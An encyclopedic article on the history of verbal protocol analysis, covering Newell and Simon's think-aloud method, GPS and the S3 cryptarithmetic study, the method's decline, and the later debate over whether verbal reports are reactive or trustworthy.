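# Verbal protocol analysis: Newell and Simon's think-aloud method

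## From introspection to recorded speech: the first protocols, up to 1961

Verbal protocol analysis is a method in psychology for studying how people solve problems. A researcher asks someone to say their thoughts aloud while working on a task, records everything they say, and tries to infer the steps in their thinking from the verbatim transcript, which is called the protocol. The best-known form of the method comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the late 1950s used protocols to build and test computer programs that they offered as theories of how a particular person thinks. Their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) gives the fullest account of their method.

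The think-aloud method is meant to record how a person reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. If someone works on a hard problem for ten minutes and then answers, an ordinary experiment records only whether the answer was right and how long it took. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) explained that a theory of thinking predicts a sequence of processes lasting a few hundred milliseconds each, but in the 1950s there were few obvious ways to get even one observation per second. Speech doesn't provide observations at that density either, but it comes much closer than timing the answer does.

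Psychologists have asked people about their thinking in several ways, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Thinking aloud means saying one's thoughts as they occur, without explaining or justifying them; Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, call this concurrent verbalization. A retrospective report is given after the task is done, so it depends on memory. Introspection here means the analysis that trained observers made of their own conscious experience in the early psychological laboratories. For example, a chess player thinking aloud talks about the bishop, while an introspector describes the mental image of the bishop or reports having no image.

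### Introspection and its critics

At the beginning of the twentieth century, Oswald Külpe's students at Würzburg became the first to study thinking by experiment, using introspection. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, describe how subjects carried out a task, explained the course of their thoughts directly afterwards, and answered the experimenter's questions about them. Külpe's group concluded that some thoughts contain no mental images. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts that Wilhelm Wundt at Leipzig and Edward Titchener at Cornell both rejected this conclusion, on different grounds. There was no obvious way to settle the dispute over "imageless thought", because each side relied on its own observers' introspective reports.

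The behaviorists concluded that introspection was a bad instrument. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that when a physicist fails to reproduce a result, colleagues look for a fault in the apparatus, but when a psychologist fails, they say the psychologist's introspection is "untrained". Watson wanted a psychology of stimulus and response that made no reference to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The American Response* counts the imageless thought dispute as prominent among the intellectual causes of behaviorism's rise, alongside social and institutional ones.

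The ban that followed was broader than the argument for it. Ericsson and Simon point out that psychologists came to condemn thinking aloud, answers to later questions and trained observers' reports alike as "introspection", while their own experiments still depended on what subjects said. A subject in a concept-learning study says "yes" or "no" to each example, and psychologists accept these answers as data. It is hard to see why the remark "I'm trying small yellow circles" should be treated differently.

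Meanwhile, some psychologists in Europe were already asking people to think aloud. Karl Duncker, a Gestalt psychologist, published work in 1935 in which people did so while working on mathematical and practical problems. He held that this was not introspection, because people thinking aloud attend to the problem rather than observe themselves. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist de Groot (1965) reports a much larger study, carried out from 1938 to 1943. He showed chess players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move while reporting their plans and calculations as fully as they could. The players included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

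De Groot chose thinking aloud partly because the other methods worked poorly. His chess positions took ten, twenty or even thirty minutes of thought, and he judged that nobody can reliably reconstruct a thought process that lasts more than a few minutes. He tried interrupting his own thinking every two minutes or so to introspect, but found that he could not pick up normally where he had left off. Still, he thought Duncker too optimistic about thinking aloud. Most of de Groot's players told him that talking slowed their thinking markedly. It was more disruptive than ordinary muttering at the board, because he had no tape recorder and needed them to name every move and square so that he could write it down. Having to report probably also made them think in a more deliberate, organized way than usual.

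The protocols also had gaps. Some steps in thinking never reach awareness, pass too quickly to report, or can't be put into words, and players sometimes didn't mention a line after noticing a mistake in it. Players also differed greatly in how they took to thinking aloud. Euwe felt little disturbed by it and produced rich protocols that he considered representative of his play, while Salo Flohr kept falling silent. Savielly Tartakower, also a chess journalist, spent the first part of one session making noncommittal literary remarks. De Groot adopted Duncker's rule that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains but gives little information about what it omits.

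De Groot's protocols revealed things that a record of moves would not. He had expected masters to calculate further ahead than weaker players, but they did not. However, he had no strict way to show that an interpretation of a protocol was right. His analysis stayed descriptive, guided by Otto Selz's theory that thinking is a series of operations in which the outcome of each step determines the next.

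### A program as the explanation

Newell and Simon began by redefining the protocol as behavior. In a footnote to *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that thinking aloud is "just as truly behavior" as circling an answer on a test. They added that what one may infer from it about processes inside the person is another question. On this view, the experimenter needn't trust the speaker's opinion about their own mind, but a theory has to account for the sounds the speaker made and their order.

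The biographical entry *Newell, Allen* describes protocol analysis as Newell and Simon's revival of introspection, whereas Simon remembered having to show that the two were quite different. That description is right if introspection covers any report of one's own thoughts. The footnote's argument still holds, because Watson objected to observers whose word was the final evidence, and the argument doesn't rely on the speaker's authority.

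They also changed what counted as an explanation of the behavior. For Newell and colleagues, the explanation is a program, a precise set of elementary operations on symbols, with rules for combining them, that generates the behavior. In their view, a program describes a person's problem solving as a differential equation describes a circuit, and the computer is used to work out what the theory predicts. They denied that this was a loose analogy between brains and computers. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, calls the use of programs as explanations the radical part of their approach, because an explanation of how people solve problems must then be able to solve problems itself.

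Their example in 1958 was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Given the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order, it proved 38. Its success depended on the order of the problems, as a student's might. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds with the earlier results in memory, but failed to prove it from the axioms alone. With one useful theorem added to the axioms as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. An exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to find some of the proofs that the program found in minutes.

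The Logic Theorist's success shows that selective search is enough to find proofs. It is much weaker evidence that people search in the same way, as Newell and colleagues acknowledged. They had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data, so they compared it with people only in general terms. A closer test needed a record of a person's steps to compare with the program's trace, the step-by-step record it leaves as it runs.

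Newell and Simon began think-aloud experiments by early 1957. Simon recalls that they extracted a mechanism they called means-ends analysis that summer from the protocol of a single subject solving logic problems. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, recalls an operator that usually reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. An operator is any mental or physical action that turns one state of a problem into another. The solver repeats this cycle, with no guarantee of success. Newell, Shaw and Simon built means-ends analysis into a new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

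### One student and twelve rules

Newell and Simon set GPS against a protocol in *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961). An engineering student sat before a blackboard with the expression (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) on it, and had to turn it into ~(~Q·P). This is a problem in logic, in which the dot stands for "and", the wedge ∨ for "or", the horseshoe ⊃ for "implies" and the tilde ~ for "not". The student didn't know that. For him it was a game with symbols and twelve rules for rewriting them. He asked for a rule, the experimenter wrote the result on the board, and he talked as he went. These are the rules that matter here:

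| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | A·B becomes B·A (likewise with ∨) |
| 2 | A ⊃ B becomes ~B ⊃ ~A |
| 5 | A ∨ B becomes ~(~A·~B), or the reverse |
| 6 | A ⊃ B becomes ~A ∨ B, or the reverse |
| 7 | (A ∨ B)·(A ∨ C) becomes A ∨ (B·C), or the reverse (likewise with · and ∨ exchanged) |
| 8 | A·B becomes A alone, or B alone |
| 12 | A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C together give A ⊃ C |

The problem has a short solution. Rule 8 splits the starting line into R ⊃ ~P and ~R ⊃ Q. Rule 2 turns R ⊃ ~P into P ⊃ ~R, which chains with ~R ⊃ Q by rule 12 to give P ⊃ Q. Rule 6 turns that into ~P ∨ Q, rule 5 turns it into ~(P·~Q), and rule 1 swaps P and ~Q. The interesting part of the session is the opening, where the student tried a different approach and got stuck.

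GPS works with three types of goal. The first is to transform one expression into another. GPS compares the two, and if it finds a difference, it sets up the second type of goal, which is to reduce that difference. To do so, it uses a table that links each kind of difference to the rules that affect it. For example, the table lists rules 1 and 2 for letters in the wrong order, and rules 5, 6 and 7 for a wrong connective. GPS picks a rule and sets up the third type of goal, which is to apply it. Often the rule doesn't fit the expression as it stands, so GPS treats the mismatch as another difference and sets up a goal to reduce it. It keeps creating goals within goals until something works or it runs out of rules to try.

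On the student's problem GPS first notices that the starting line contains R and the target doesn't. It therefore sets out to delete R. Here is the opening of the student's protocol beside what GPS did:

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Wants to eliminate one side of the line with rule 8 | Goal: delete R. Tries rule 8 |
| Drops the idea, because he would lose "either the Q or the P" | Gets R ⊃ ~P, finds Q missing, rejects it. Gets ~R ⊃ Q, finds P missing, rejects it |
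| Looks for a way to get rid of the horseshoes; asks for rule 6 on both sides, to see if he can then apply rule 7 | Goal: apply rule 7. Needs wedges, so applies rule 6 to the left side, then to the right |
| "I can almost apply rule 7, but one R needs a tilde" | Tries rule 7 again. Goal: change the sign of the R on the right |
| "I should have used rule 6 on only the left-hand side" | Applies rule 6 in reverse to the right side |
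| Tries rule 7, runs into the horseshoe, scans the rules, sighs, says he is lost | Needs a wedge on the right again, rejects that goal, finds nothing more to try |

Rule 7 appeals to both of them because it would merge the two R's into one, but it can't be applied here. It needs ~R ∨ something on each side, and the right side can be written only with ~R and a horseshoe or with R and a wedge. Rule 6 converts between these two forms, but it changes the sign of R whenever it changes the connective.

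The rule 8 episode is the most impressive agreement between the student and GPS. Nothing happened on the blackboard, so a record of the student's moves would not include it. Yet his remark makes sense if he applied the rule in his head, compared the result with the target and saw that a letter he needed was missing, which is what GPS does. Newell and Simon also pointed to finer matches. The student mentioned Q before P, the order in which GPS finds them missing, and both he and the program tried to change the R on the right, although changing the other one would also have worked. Both work from left to right, which is unsurprising for someone who reads English.

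The student's "should have" remark shows him going back to a step he had already taken, judging it a mistake and replacing it. GPS does nothing comparable; it reaches the same expression as the student, (~R ∨ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q), by applying rule 6 backwards to the current line.

Newell and Simon counted five exceptions, of varying seriousness, to the fit between the student's protocol and the GPS trace. Early on, the student remarked that the expression looked too complicated to work with first, and nothing in the trace corresponds to this. He handled the two results of rule 8 together, and did the same with rule 6 on the two sides, whereas GPS takes them one at a time. He also corrected himself, and he tried some rules in his head but had others written on the board, a distinction that GPS doesn't make.

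They also called the test one-sided. It counts against the program if the student says something the program has no way to produce, but not if the program takes a step the student never mentions, since people leave out much of what they think and he may have taken the step silently. Because the program doesn't produce English, someone has to decide that a remark about getting rid of a horseshoe matches a goal to change a connective, and here the people who made those decisions had also written the program.

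Newell and Simon themselves warned that GPS is a large program to fit to such a small amount of data. With so many parts to adjust, a fair match to a few minutes of one person's talk is not very surprising, especially since the program's central idea came from a logic protocol. The mismatches are harder to explain away. The subject looked back at a finished step and regretted it, and no new entry in the table of differences would let GPS do the same.

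## From one transcript to a running model: Human Problem Solving and its decline, 1967 to the 1990s

Newell and Simon brought GPS to the engineering student's protocol as a finished program. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they also worked in the other direction, starting from one person's transcript and building a program for that person. Ohlsson divides the procedure into four steps:

1. Find the concepts the person uses to think about the problem and the moves they consider. These make up the person's problem space.
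2. Go through the transcript utterance by utterance and code it as a path through that space.
3. For each kind of move, look at every point where the person made it, find what those points have in common, and write a rule for making the move in such situations.
4. Run the rules as a computer program and compare its steps with the person's.

The analyst works upward from the data in the first three steps and finds out only in the fourth whether the rules can solve the problem.

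### Problem spaces

A problem space consists of the states of knowledge a solver can be in and the operators that lead from one state to another. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of Cathy, a nine-year-old who thought aloud while working out how three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds could cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. She talked almost entirely about who should sail where, so VanLehn describes each of her states as a list of which bank each man and the boat are on, with sailing as the only operator. Her problem space doesn't include the river's current because she never mentioned it.

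Two people can represent the same problem in different spaces, and one space may be far easier to search than the other. In a 1971 article with the same title as their book, *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell ask how to arrange a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players in the fewest matches. Someone who tries to compare all the possible draws will never finish. But every match eliminates one player, so any draw takes 108 matches.

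Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary ideas about how people arrive at one problem space rather than another. Their method doesn't explain this, because the analyst infers the space from the protocol of a person who is already working in it.

### S3 and the sum of two names

The book's most thorough analysis concerns a man known as S3, whose protocol Newell had first analyzed in a 1967 report. S3 had to replace each letter with a different digit so that the sum came out right. He knew only that D = 5. The solution is on the right:

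```
  DONALD        526485
+ GERALD      + 197485
--------      --------
  ROBERT        723970
```

The nine remaining letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 362,880 ways. Simon and Newell estimated from protocols that people get through about ten states of knowledge a minute, yet many solve this puzzle in ten minutes or less. They can do so because a few columns determine most of the letters. Counting from the right, column 1 is 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into column 2. Column 5 is O + E = O, which works only if E is 0 or if E is 9 with a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. In column 3, two A's plus a carry must end in 9, so A is 4 and the carry is 1. Column 2 adds two L's and a 1, so R is odd. Column 6 makes R greater than 5, and 9 is already used, so R is 7. G must then be 1 and L must be 8, which leaves only N, B and O. According to Simon and Newell, people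 who solve the puzzle assign the letters in roughly this order.

Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, published a short version of the S3 analysis. They simplified the figures, so what follows illustrates the method but not the full model. The experimenter told S3 to talk all the time and say whatever was on his mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If he fell silent for more than a moment, the experimenter would say "please talk". A tape recorder ran throughout, and someone noted each time S3 wrote something down.

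In the simplified problem space, S3 can know seven kinds of thing. He can infer that a letter equals a digit, or assume it. He can also know that a letter or a carry is odd, even, greater than a digit, smaller than a digit, or possibly equal to one. His state at any moment is the set of all such facts he has. He produces new facts with four operators: processing a column, assigning a value, generating the possible values, and testing whether a digit is allowed for a letter.

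The rules that choose among these operators form a production system, an ordered list of condition-action rules, of which the solver carries out the first whose condition holds. Waterman and Newell print four of S3's:

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A letter or carry has a known value | Find a column that contains it and process that column |
| P2 | The goal is to find the value of one letter | Find a column that contains it and process the column for that letter |
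| P9 | The goal is to find the values of a set of letters | Pick one letter and make its value the goal |
| P11 | S3 has inferred a letter's value | Test whether the letter can have that value |

S3 began by repeating to himself, from the instructions, that each letter has one value and that there are ten letters. The trace starts at his fifth phrase, with D = 5 and the goal of finding the values of all the letters.

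| Phrases | S3 | Rule and operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Looks at the two D's, says that each is 5, "therefore, T is zero" | P1: find a column with D and process it | Column 1: T = 0, and a carry of 1 into column 2 |
| | Says nothing about this | P11: test whether T can be 0 | It can |
| 10–11 | Asks himself whether there are any other T's | P1: look for another column with T | None |
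| 14–19 | Mentions the A's, the L's and the R's | P9: pick a letter | R |
| 20 | "2 L's equal an R" | P2: find a column with R | Column 2 |
| 21–22 | Says he is carrying a 1, so R has to be odd | P2: process column 2 for R | R is odd |

Some of what S3 said has no counterpart in the trace. At phrases 12 and 13 he noticed the third D, at the far left, and realized that he had a 5 there too. The four rules also don't fully determine the order of events. Once T = 0, the conditions of both P1 and P11 hold. P1 comes first in the list, but P11 acts first in the trace. Waterman and Newell warn that nobody can derive the order from this fragment of the rules.

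S3 then went over column 2 again. He said that this was because of the two L's: any two numbers added together make an even number, and the 1 makes it odd. (He must have meant any number added to itself.) Newell and Simon recorded such returns in a problem behavior graph, a diagram of the solver's path in which time runs from left to right and then down. Each visit to a state gets its own node, even if the solver has been there before:

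```
D = 5 --column 1--> T = 0, carry 1 --column 2--> R is odd
                          |
                    T = 0, carry 1 --column 2--> R is odd
```

The lower line shows S3 back where he was before he processed column 2, reaching the same result again. A list of his conclusions would contain "R is odd" only once. But he may have worked the column out once and then told the experimenter why the answer was right, in which case the lower branch records an explanation rather than more problem solving. The four printed rules don't produce the return, and Waterman and Newell say that would take more rules.

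A model of S3 also has to reproduce his mistakes. At phrase 35 he concluded that G has to be even. In the analysis, he got this by processing column 6 with D = 5 and R odd, since 5 plus an even number is odd. He would have been right if nothing carried over from column 5, but a 1 does, and G is 1. Waterman and Newell report that earlier hand analyses had produced two different programs for how he processed a column, and that neither fully accounted for the 70 recorded cases.

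The full model still matches most of the session. VanLehn (1989) gives the book's figures in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*. S3's complete graph has 267 nodes. The program produced 237 of them, along with 23 that weren't in the graph. Newell and Simon subtracted the extra nodes from the matching ones to get 214 out of 267, or 80 percent, a calculation VanLehn calls "quite ad hoc".

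A bigger problem than the formula is that Newell and Simon had induced the rules from the same transcript. The 80 percent therefore measures how well the rules summarize this session, and is only weak evidence of how well they would predict S3's next puzzle. Waterman and Newell point out that an analyst could always write a separate rule for every node. Such a program would fit perfectly without explaining anything. A good fit is impressive only to the extent that a few rules account for many steps.

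### Steps that nobody voiced

In the trace, S3 knows about the carry at phrase 7, when he works out that T is 0. He first mentions it at phrase 21, just after saying that two L's equal an R. The analysis assumes that he knew it all along and had no reason to bring it up, but he may have forgotten about it, and his "of course" may mark the moment it came back to him.

Analysts make such decisions throughout a protocol. Waterman and Newell had to spell out the reasoning because they wanted a program, PAS-I, to do the coding. That reasoning rests on two principles: an operator must have produced each thing the solver knows, and whatever the solver has found out remains available afterwards. In one of their made-up examples, a solver says that R is 7 without giving a reason. This could have come from column 6 if G were 2, or from column 2 if L were 3 and a 1 were carried in. The second explanation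 agrees better with what the solver already knows. The analysis therefore includes three silent steps: adding up column 1, choosing 3 for L and adding up column 2. But L = 8 would also make R = 7, and 8 is the correct digit. Waterman and Newell said that they had not yet looked into whether other descriptions would fit the same words, or how to choose between them.

An analyst who fills in a step this way infers it from the spoken remark and the assumed problem space, so a program that takes the same step provides no further evidence for the model. As with GPS, only what the solver says can count against the program. In one of Waterman and Newell's examples, the program finds T = 0, but the solver says that T is 6.

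How much the gaps in a transcript matter depends on the claim. Newell and Simon claimed in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964) that players consider no more than about a hundred positions in fifteen minutes or so of thought. Players leave some positions unmentioned, so the count is too low, but Newell and Simon judged that the true figure was at most double. Some chess programs of the time examined up to 800,000 positions, far more than people would consider even if the estimate were ten times too low. S3's transcript can't settle the much finer question of whether he remembered his carry at phrase 7 or phrase 21.

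### Drawing knowledge from experts

According to VanLehn's 1988 survey, researchers turned in the late 1970s from puzzles to tasks that require a lot of knowledge, such as physics and medical diagnosis. Engineers were also trying to build expert systems, programs that use experts' knowledge to solve problems in a specialist field, and thinking aloud became one way to get that knowledge. In *The Think Aloud Method*, van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) compare it with asking architects how they design and with studying their sketches. Architects who are asked tend to reconstruct the process from memory, and may describe the formal methods they learned in training instead of what they do. Their sketches show the products of their thinking but leave out much of the reasoning. In a study by Ronald Hamel, architects thought aloud for up to two hours while designing a play facility for children.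 One of them replaced a water tap with a water tub, then worried that the tub would make a mess in winter. An engineer could put such an objection into a program as a reason against a design. However, a program that contains an expert's knowledge doesn't necessarily model how the expert thinks. VanLehn notes that expert systems often relied on extensive searches that human experts don't seem to make.

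### Why psychologists gave up the method

Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie-Mellon and used it in his own research, dates its decline to the late 1980s and early 1990s. It declined partly because a single problem-solving session, which counts as one data point, could take 10 to 30 hours to analyze. The analysis of S3's 20-minute protocol in *Human Problem Solving* runs to 95 pages, and Ohlsson himself needed 46 pages for a four-minute protocol. Journals had no room for papers this long, and advisers steered their doctoral students toward quicker methods.

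The deeper problem was how to combine results from different people, which a faster method of analysis would not have solved. People differ in their methods of solving problems, as well as in speed and accuracy. In one of Ohlsson's studies, people read a description of colored blocks in a stack and had to say which block was immediately below the blue one. Some pictured the whole stack and read off the answer, while others used the clues to rule out one block after another. These are different problem spaces, with different rules for searching them. Nobody knows how to average two sets of rules the way an experimenter averages solution times. After analyzing the protocols, a researcher could report only that one person solved the problem one way and another person solved it a different way.

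In 1980 Ohlsson proposed a "strategy grammar", a set of rules for generating all the strategies that people might use on a given type of problem. It summarized the strategies, but he couldn't say what it revealed about problem solving in general, and he never made a second. Douglas Lenat observed that rules of thumb are most useful when they are either very specific or very general. "Press the red button at the front left" helps with one projector, and "find the power button" helps with any machine, but a rule for projectors in general is less precise than the first and less widely applicable than the second. Ohlsson knows of no other regularity of this sort, and suspects that Lenat's may be a fact about the world rather than about people.

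This is why he came to see the detailed models as overfitting, which means adjusting a theory to the accidents of one set of data. If strategies vary endlessly across tasks, people and days, then a program that reproduces every step of S3's session may capture mostly things that will never happen again. The 80 percent fit doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the same session used to write the rules.

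Newell and others instead looked for generality in the mental machinery that carries out any strategy. Production systems flourished in this research. Anderson (1993), for example, explained the acquisition of a complex skill as learning each of its rules separately. But this machinery works in steps of about 50 milliseconds to a few tenths of a second, so researchers tested their theories on tasks that take seconds at most. Ohlsson compares studying problem solving this way to looking at an elephant from an inch away.

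Psychologists kept collecting protocols, but they began to code and count them. In this method, the researcher sorts the utterances into categories, counts how many fall into each, and compares the totals between groups of people. This solves the problem of aggregation, because counts are easy to average. But it discards the order of events, which Newell and Simon regarded as the main thing a protocol offers. For example, S3's return to column 2 would be counted as another remark about a column, with no record that it was a return.

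Ohlsson believes that the detailed analyses proved their main point early on, that solving an unfamiliar problem can be broken down into steps a program can carry out, and that each later success proved the same thing again. He still puts heuristic search, in which rules of thumb guide the choice of moves to try, at the center of any theory of problem solving. But he also argues that anything able to solve an unfamiliar problem has to try moves, judge the results and try something else. If he is right, no protocol could have refuted the idea that people solve such problems by heuristic search, and the 95 pages on S3 are a weak test of it.

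The protocols did provide evidence about how people search. Simon and Newell describe a strategy of keeping a list of promising positions and always continuing from the best one. A chess program that used it seemed much more efficient than the way people search, but people didn't use it in chess or in the other tasks Newell and Simon studied closely. De Groot's chess players followed one line of play until they could judge it, then returned to the position on the board and started another. Simon and Newell attributed this to short-term memory, which is too small to hold the list. This is the kind of regularity across people and tasks that Ohlsson found missing, though it concerns the limits on strategies rather than the strategies themselves.

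Close analysis of a single person can also show that a general claim is false. VanLehn had argued that people learn new procedures only when they get stuck. In the 1989 study, he tested this on a protocol that Yuichiro Anzai and Simon had published ten years earlier, of a woman working for 90 minutes on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Anzai and Simon had summarized her progress as a series of four strategies. By 1989 three other programs that learned in very different ways could reproduce some or all of the same changes, so the summary wasn't enough to choose between them. VanLehn went through the protocol line by line and found 11 points at which she acquired or changed a rule. She was stuck at eight of them but had no trouble continuing at the other three, so he concluded that the claim had been too strong.

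## Can verbal reports be trusted? The dispute since 1977

To infer S3's thinking from his words, Newell and Simon had to assume that the two were connected. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave psychologists a reason to doubt such connections. They argued that people often can't tell what caused their own judgments and choices, and that when asked, they offer a plausible theory without realizing it is only a theory.

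In one study, 52 passersby in a store looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

The stockings show that people can be wrong about a cause, but not where their wrong answers come from. For that, Nisbett and Wilson relied on an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities, then rated how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Other people, who never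 saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgment. In this table of correlations, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Judgment | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers knew what had shaped their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated .98 with the true effects. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common-sense theories about what influences people, which happen to be right about intelligence. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

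Critics later reanalyzed the data and concluded that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies did not show that people could never report accurately.

### Ericsson and Simon's model

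Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 with a model of how people produce reports. Experiments that involve weighing things need at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance, they argued, and experiments that use speech need a theory of speech. Theirs has three main premises:

1. Short-term memory holds only what a person has most recently heeded, meaning attended to. It has room for perhaps four familiar items.
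2. People can report the contents of short-term memory directly. Some of it also reaches long-term memory, but retrieving it from there is slower and less reliable.
3. Recognition, simple recall and well-practiced skills put only their results into short-term memory, and none of the steps in between.

Their example is multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. At various points short-term memory might hold 45, 17, the 7 that the person is multiplying by, the 3 to carry, the intermediate product 315, and finally 765. The person can report any of these while it is still in short-term memory. But someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls that the answer is 7, and has nothing to report about how they got it. If a researcher insists on an explanation, the person has to make one up from general knowledge.

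The model also predicts when talking will interfere with thinking. It distinguishes three levels of verbalization:

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says aloud what is already in words | "Carry the 3" | None |
| 2 | Puts into words what is in another form, such as an image | Naming a puzzle move that one is picturing | Slower thinking that follows the same course |
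| 3 | Selects, explains or infers | Giving a reason for every move | Thinking may take a different course |

Thinking aloud involves only Levels 1 and 2, which is why it excludes explanations.

The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone used X as a subgoal. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. Naming X in response to "Did you use any subgoals, and if so, which ones?" is better evidence, although the person still knows from the question what sort of answer to look for. The best evidence is an unprompted remark about trying to get X first.

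Ericsson and Simon argued that most of the studies in the 1977 review asked people for information that had never been in their short-term memory. In one study, the experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. They could not remember the answer, because they had not compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks. The stocking study fits this account too, since the effect of position shows up only when someone counts many shoppers' choices.

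They also objected that the questions often came too late. That objection doesn't apply to a study in which Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then do tasks such as naming a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Right after the task, nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead they said, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. The model's third premise explains this, because the student heeds "Tide" when it comes to mind but not the process that brought it there.

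The two sides hardly disagree about what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, and a protocol analyst needs little more than that. S3 said that two L's equal an R, and Newell and Simon supplied the rule that led him to that column. The 1977 experiments are strong evidence against relying on S3 to state the rule, but much weaker evidence against recording what he said.

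Even so, having to talk may change a person's thinking, a problem called reactivity. The report may also be incomplete, or it may lack veridicality, meaning that it describes thoughts the person never had.

### Reactivity

Asking people for explanations changes how they think. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1962 experiment in which people practicing the Tower of Hanoi had to give a reason for each move. These participants found shorter solutions than those who gave no reasons, and later did better on a version with more disks. In a follow-up, giving the reasons silently worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from having to find a reason rather than from saying it aloud.

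Early comparisons suggested that plain thinking aloud did not change how people solved problems. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for logic proofs with 64 Yale students who silently worked on the same two problems. Both groups explored much the same parts of the problem space and found solutions about equally often. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, and few studies of the time had proper control groups.

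Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran a stricter test. Twenty-four students each did four tasks, 45 test problems apiece, under different conditions that included silence and thinking aloud. The tasks were unscrambling five-letter words, choosing which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, adding three three-digit numbers, and Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing figure in a pattern. Compared with silence, thinking aloud had these effects:

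| Task | Expected risk | Accuracy | Time on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Slower at most | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Gambles | Slower at most | Up 20 percentage points | 22% longer |
| Addition | Disruption, because the running totals fill short-term memory | Down 14 percentage points | 7% longer, not significant |
| Raven's matrices | Disruption, because people must turn pictures into words | No significant change | 7% longer, not significant |

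Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not yet use the theory to identify which tasks were safe for thinking aloud. The theory failed most clearly on the gambles. Ericsson and Simon had warned about the result for addition, and in their 1980 article they had predicted little more than a slowdown for pictures. Each accuracy figure comes from only six people, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

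The gambles required tedious mental multiplication, and Russo and colleagues speculate that people took fewer shortcuts when someone was listening. If they are right, a protocol of the task would show more careful thinking than people normally do. De Groot had suspected the same of his chess players.

Another worry concerns insight problems, in which people get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, give the example of a boy whose father dies in a car accident. At the hospital the doctor cries, "This child is my son!" People who assume that the doctor is a man can't work out who the doctor is. On their account, the missing idea, that doctors can be mothers, may slowly become more active in memory before it reaches awareness. Talking draws attention to ideas people can already put into words, which may keep the missing idea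 from reaching awareness.

In their first experiment, people who stopped partway through to describe their strategies solved fewer insight problems than people who stopped to do something unrelated. A second experiment showed that the unrelated-task group hadn't done better simply because they'd had a break. The third experiment is the most damaging to Ericsson and Simon's position because people thought aloud without being asked to explain anything. They solved fewer insight problems than people who worked silently, but did as well on ordinary problems. In the fourth, encouraging people to consider other approaches didn't remove the effect.

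Ericsson (2002) defended the model by contrasting such findings with procedures that let people express their thoughts freely. This is a good answer to related work in which people had more trouble recognizing a face after describing it, since describing a face on request isn't thinking aloud, but it is a poor answer to the third experiment. Later results don't settle the matter. In one set of experiments, thinking aloud did not harm performance on three insight problems. In another, people who thought aloud eventually solved as many problems as people who worked silently, but lagged behind for more than half of the time allowed.

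In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared some form of talking with silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −.03), whether or not the task was mainly visual. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. All the procedures tended to slow people down. The model predicts this difference between thinking aloud and explaining, which is the best evidence for the model. A 2025 experiment with the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, also found that thinking aloud slowed answers but did not detectably change which problems were hard.

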